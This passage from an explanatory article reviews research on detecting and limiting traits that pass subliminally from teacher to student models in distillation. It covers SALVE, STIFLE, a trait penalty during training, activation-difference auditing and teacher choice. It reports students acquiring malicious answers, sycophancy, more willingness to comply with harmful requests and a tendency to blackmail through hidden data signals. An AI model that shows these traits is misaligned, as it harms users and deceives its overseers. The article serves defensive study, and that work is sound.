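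SALVE did much worse when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, its final prompt named the animal in 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, one of its drafts named the animal, but SALVE selected a different draft that fitted the data better. The count of 22 is generous because it includes any prompt that contained the animal's name, even one that asked whether all dogs should be neutered. Real teachers usually get their dispositions from training rather than a prompt, so these results are probably the better guide to how SALVE would do in practice.

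SALVE can also find a trait that the student doesn't acquire. Llama students hardly changed after training on the number lists, but SALVE still identified the animals. Llama students did acquire the preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent each token, so the detection wasn't a false alarm.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from preference pairs. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs that would make a model more sycophantic, and ran SALVE on them three times with each of five models. Another model read each recovered prompt ten times, each time making five guesses about how a student would behave. For 10 of the 15 prompts, the guesses included sycophancy more than half the time. When the pairs came from a random sample, the guesses almost never included it. One exception was an empty prompt, for which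 they included sycophancy four times out of ten, so a model given five guesses can sometimes name a trait without any evidence.

Hu and colleagues didn't test SALVE on reasoning traces. They warn that a single prompt may describe only a dataset's most noticeable effect. In reasoning traces, that effect could easily be the teacher's layout or tone rather than its values.

### What several datasets have in common

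Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, another method that doesn't need a named trait, and they did test it on reasoning traces. It requires several datasets from one teacher. A hidden trait should change the student's weights in much the same way whichever dataset the student learns from, while the skills it learns will vary between datasets.

The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset, then subtract the base model's weights to get an update. The average of these updates mostly reflects skill, because the trait's effect is small. They therefore divide the average change in each direction by its variance across the datasets, as in this invented example:

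| Dataset | Change towards owls | Change towards a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.9 | 8 |
| News summaries | 1.1 | 8 |
| Mathematics traces | 1.0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.0067 | 8 |
| Average ÷ variance | 150 | 0.75 |

The average update points mostly towards the skill. After the division, the result points almost entirely towards owls.

A real update has about 20 million components, and nobody knows beforehand which direction is which. STIFLE multiplies the average update by the inverse of the updates' covariance matrix, which has the same effect as the division but doesn't require labeling the directions.

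Egan and colleagues prove a limit on the error. They define a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its average. Apart from a small extra term, the share of the result's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

(inconsistency of the trait / lowest inconsistency of any skill)²

In the example this is (0.0067 / 0.22)², or about 0.0009. The proof assumes that the trait affects every update about equally and that its strength doesn't depend on which skills a dataset uses.

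To learn what the direction means, the researchers shift the student far along it and see how its answers change. With a large enough shift, the student mentioned the animal even when asked about other subjects. To remove the trait, they subtract part of the student's update along the direction.

They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten carriers, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning traces. For each carrier, they estimated the direction from the other nine carriers. Removing the right amount of this direction eliminated the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks they measured. A developer can find the direction without knowing the trait, but must identify the trait to judge how much to remove.

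STIFLE always produces a direction, even if the teacher has no unusual trait. Egan and colleagues don't report how often people could name the trait from the student's answers, or what STIFLE finds with a neutral teacher, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. A harmless habit that appears in all of a teacher's writing, such as checking every answer, might look just like a hidden trait.

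The tests also suited the method, because the same system prompt produced the trait in every dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly matters less, since the student won't show it reliably. Gemini's date confusion may be a counterexample. The student acquired it, even though the transfer depended heavily on 734 prompts involving dates and would probably vary widely between datasets on different subjects.

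### Limiting a trait during training

When developers know which trait to prevent, they can limit it as the student trains. Liu, Dong and colleagues start with questions that have both trait-like and neutral answers, such as "owl" and "dog" for a favourite animal. They measure how probable the base model finds each answer under system prompts with and without the trait, and use the differences to build a score for the trait. During training, they recalculate the student's score every five steps and add a penalty if it has drifted outside a narrow band around its starting value:

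total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (distance outside the band)²

They set λ to 0.05. If the band extends 0.2 on either side of the starting value and the student has drifted by 1.2, the penalty is 0.05 × (1.2 − 0.2)² = 0.05. There is no penalty inside the band.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, and for the one preference that clearly transferred to Llama-3.1-8B, with number lists as the carrier:

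| Student and trait | Before training (%) | Ordinary training (%) | With the penalty (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 | −0.08 |
| Qwen, cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 | −0.06 |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 | −0.10 |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 | −0.14 |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.00 |
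| Llama, owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 | −4.34 |

The penalty reduced every trait, though some malicious answers remained. Task accuracy fell by several points for Llama but hardly at all for Qwen. The only task was continuing number lists, so these figures don't show whether the penalty would make a student worse at mathematics or programming.

A simpler defence is to penalise any departure from the base model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that this reduced malicious answers to 3.6 per cent but also lowered task accuracy by 12 points. A targeted penalty lowers accuracy less because the student can still change in other ways.

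The penalty can work even if the score it uses isn't exactly right. When the researchers shuffled the animal labels before building the score, the penalty still reduced the owl preference from 15.4 to 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the correct score. A penalty on a random unrelated direction had little effect. Perhaps the shuffled score still limited changes in how the student answers questions about animals in general.

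The method also worked when the trait was passed on through mathematics solutions, reducing the student's owl preference from 18.7 to 1.5 per cent. This is the closest the researchers came to testing it on reasoning traces. They also used it to limit two traits at once, with a teacher that loved owls and gave malicious answers. The student's owl preference fell from 21.3 to 1.7 per cent, and its malicious answers fell from 43.1 per cent to zero.

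A defence with a fixed target might stop working during longer training. Liu and colleagues cite BLOCK-EM, a related method that limits chosen internal features. It suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but the behaviour later returned, possibly because another internal mechanism had begun to produce it.

Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the prompt that produced the teacher's trait into the student's training examples, so the student can learn to show the trait only when that prompt is present. The developer again has to know what the trait is.

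### Comparing the student with its base model

After training, a developer can look for changes inside the student. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the difference between each model's two versions.

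This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers used two methods to interpret the difference. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model turn its activations into words, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number lists, the first method produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about "cat coffee".

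They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the models before describing the fine-tuning. It identified the general subject or aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. All 33 models had something to find, so these figures are hit rates and do not measure false alarms.

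The agent didn't need to be told what to look for, whereas the probe that found a silent owl preference in Vo and colleagues' lineages could detect only that preference. But just one of the 33 models had acquired its trait subliminally, and none had been trained on reasoning traces. Most had learned false facts from documents written to teach them.

The differences are probably so easy to read because all the fine-tuning examples shared a subject. A model can predict such examples better if it keeps that subject active all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting web text.

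The method would probably work less well on a typical distilled model. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly weakened the signal, and when there were as many web texts as examples, the agent mostly failed. Broad chat training left little or no readable signal. A student trained on millions of varied reasoning traces might therefore show nothing, or only signs that it had learned to reason step by step. Comparing it with a student trained on another teacher's traces for the same prompts might help by cancelling out what both students had learned.

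### Choosing a teacher or rewriting its traces

Developers can also reduce the risk by choosing a teacher whose dispositions they want. In Tang and Yen's tests with reasoning traces, students of the harm-avoiding teachers usually put people at risk less often than students of the unaltered teachers. But a cautious teacher didn't stop Qwen2.5-7B from becoming more willing to comply with harmful requests.

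Choosing a teacher with a different base model works well against traits hidden in number lists. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model wrote 40,000 lists under a prompt to love owls, and each student trained on the 10,000 lists from a given teacher that had the largest preference gaps according to that student. The table shows how often the students named the owl:

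| Teacher | Qwen student (%) | Llama student (%) | Gemma student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Malicious answers followed a similar pattern. They made up 45 per cent of the answers when Qwen was both teacher and student, but less than 1 per cent whenever the two models differed.

Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's offers much less protection when the data contain ordinary language. Attitudes to harm passed from Qwen3-32B to Ministral and Granite through science traces, and a tendency to blackmail passed from Gemma 4 to Nemotron. Hu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select preference pairs, and these pairs also made students from other model families more sycophantic or misaligned.

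A different model could also rewrite the traces. Like translation, this would keep the opinions they state and could add some of the rewriting model's own habits. It may also leave some hidden signals in place. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in which a trait passed from teacher to student through faithful paraphrases when both had the same base model.

In *TraceForge*, a Qwen model replaced Claude Fable 5's reasoning but not its answers. Wang tested only the student model's programming skill, so we don't know which dispositions the student acquired from either model.
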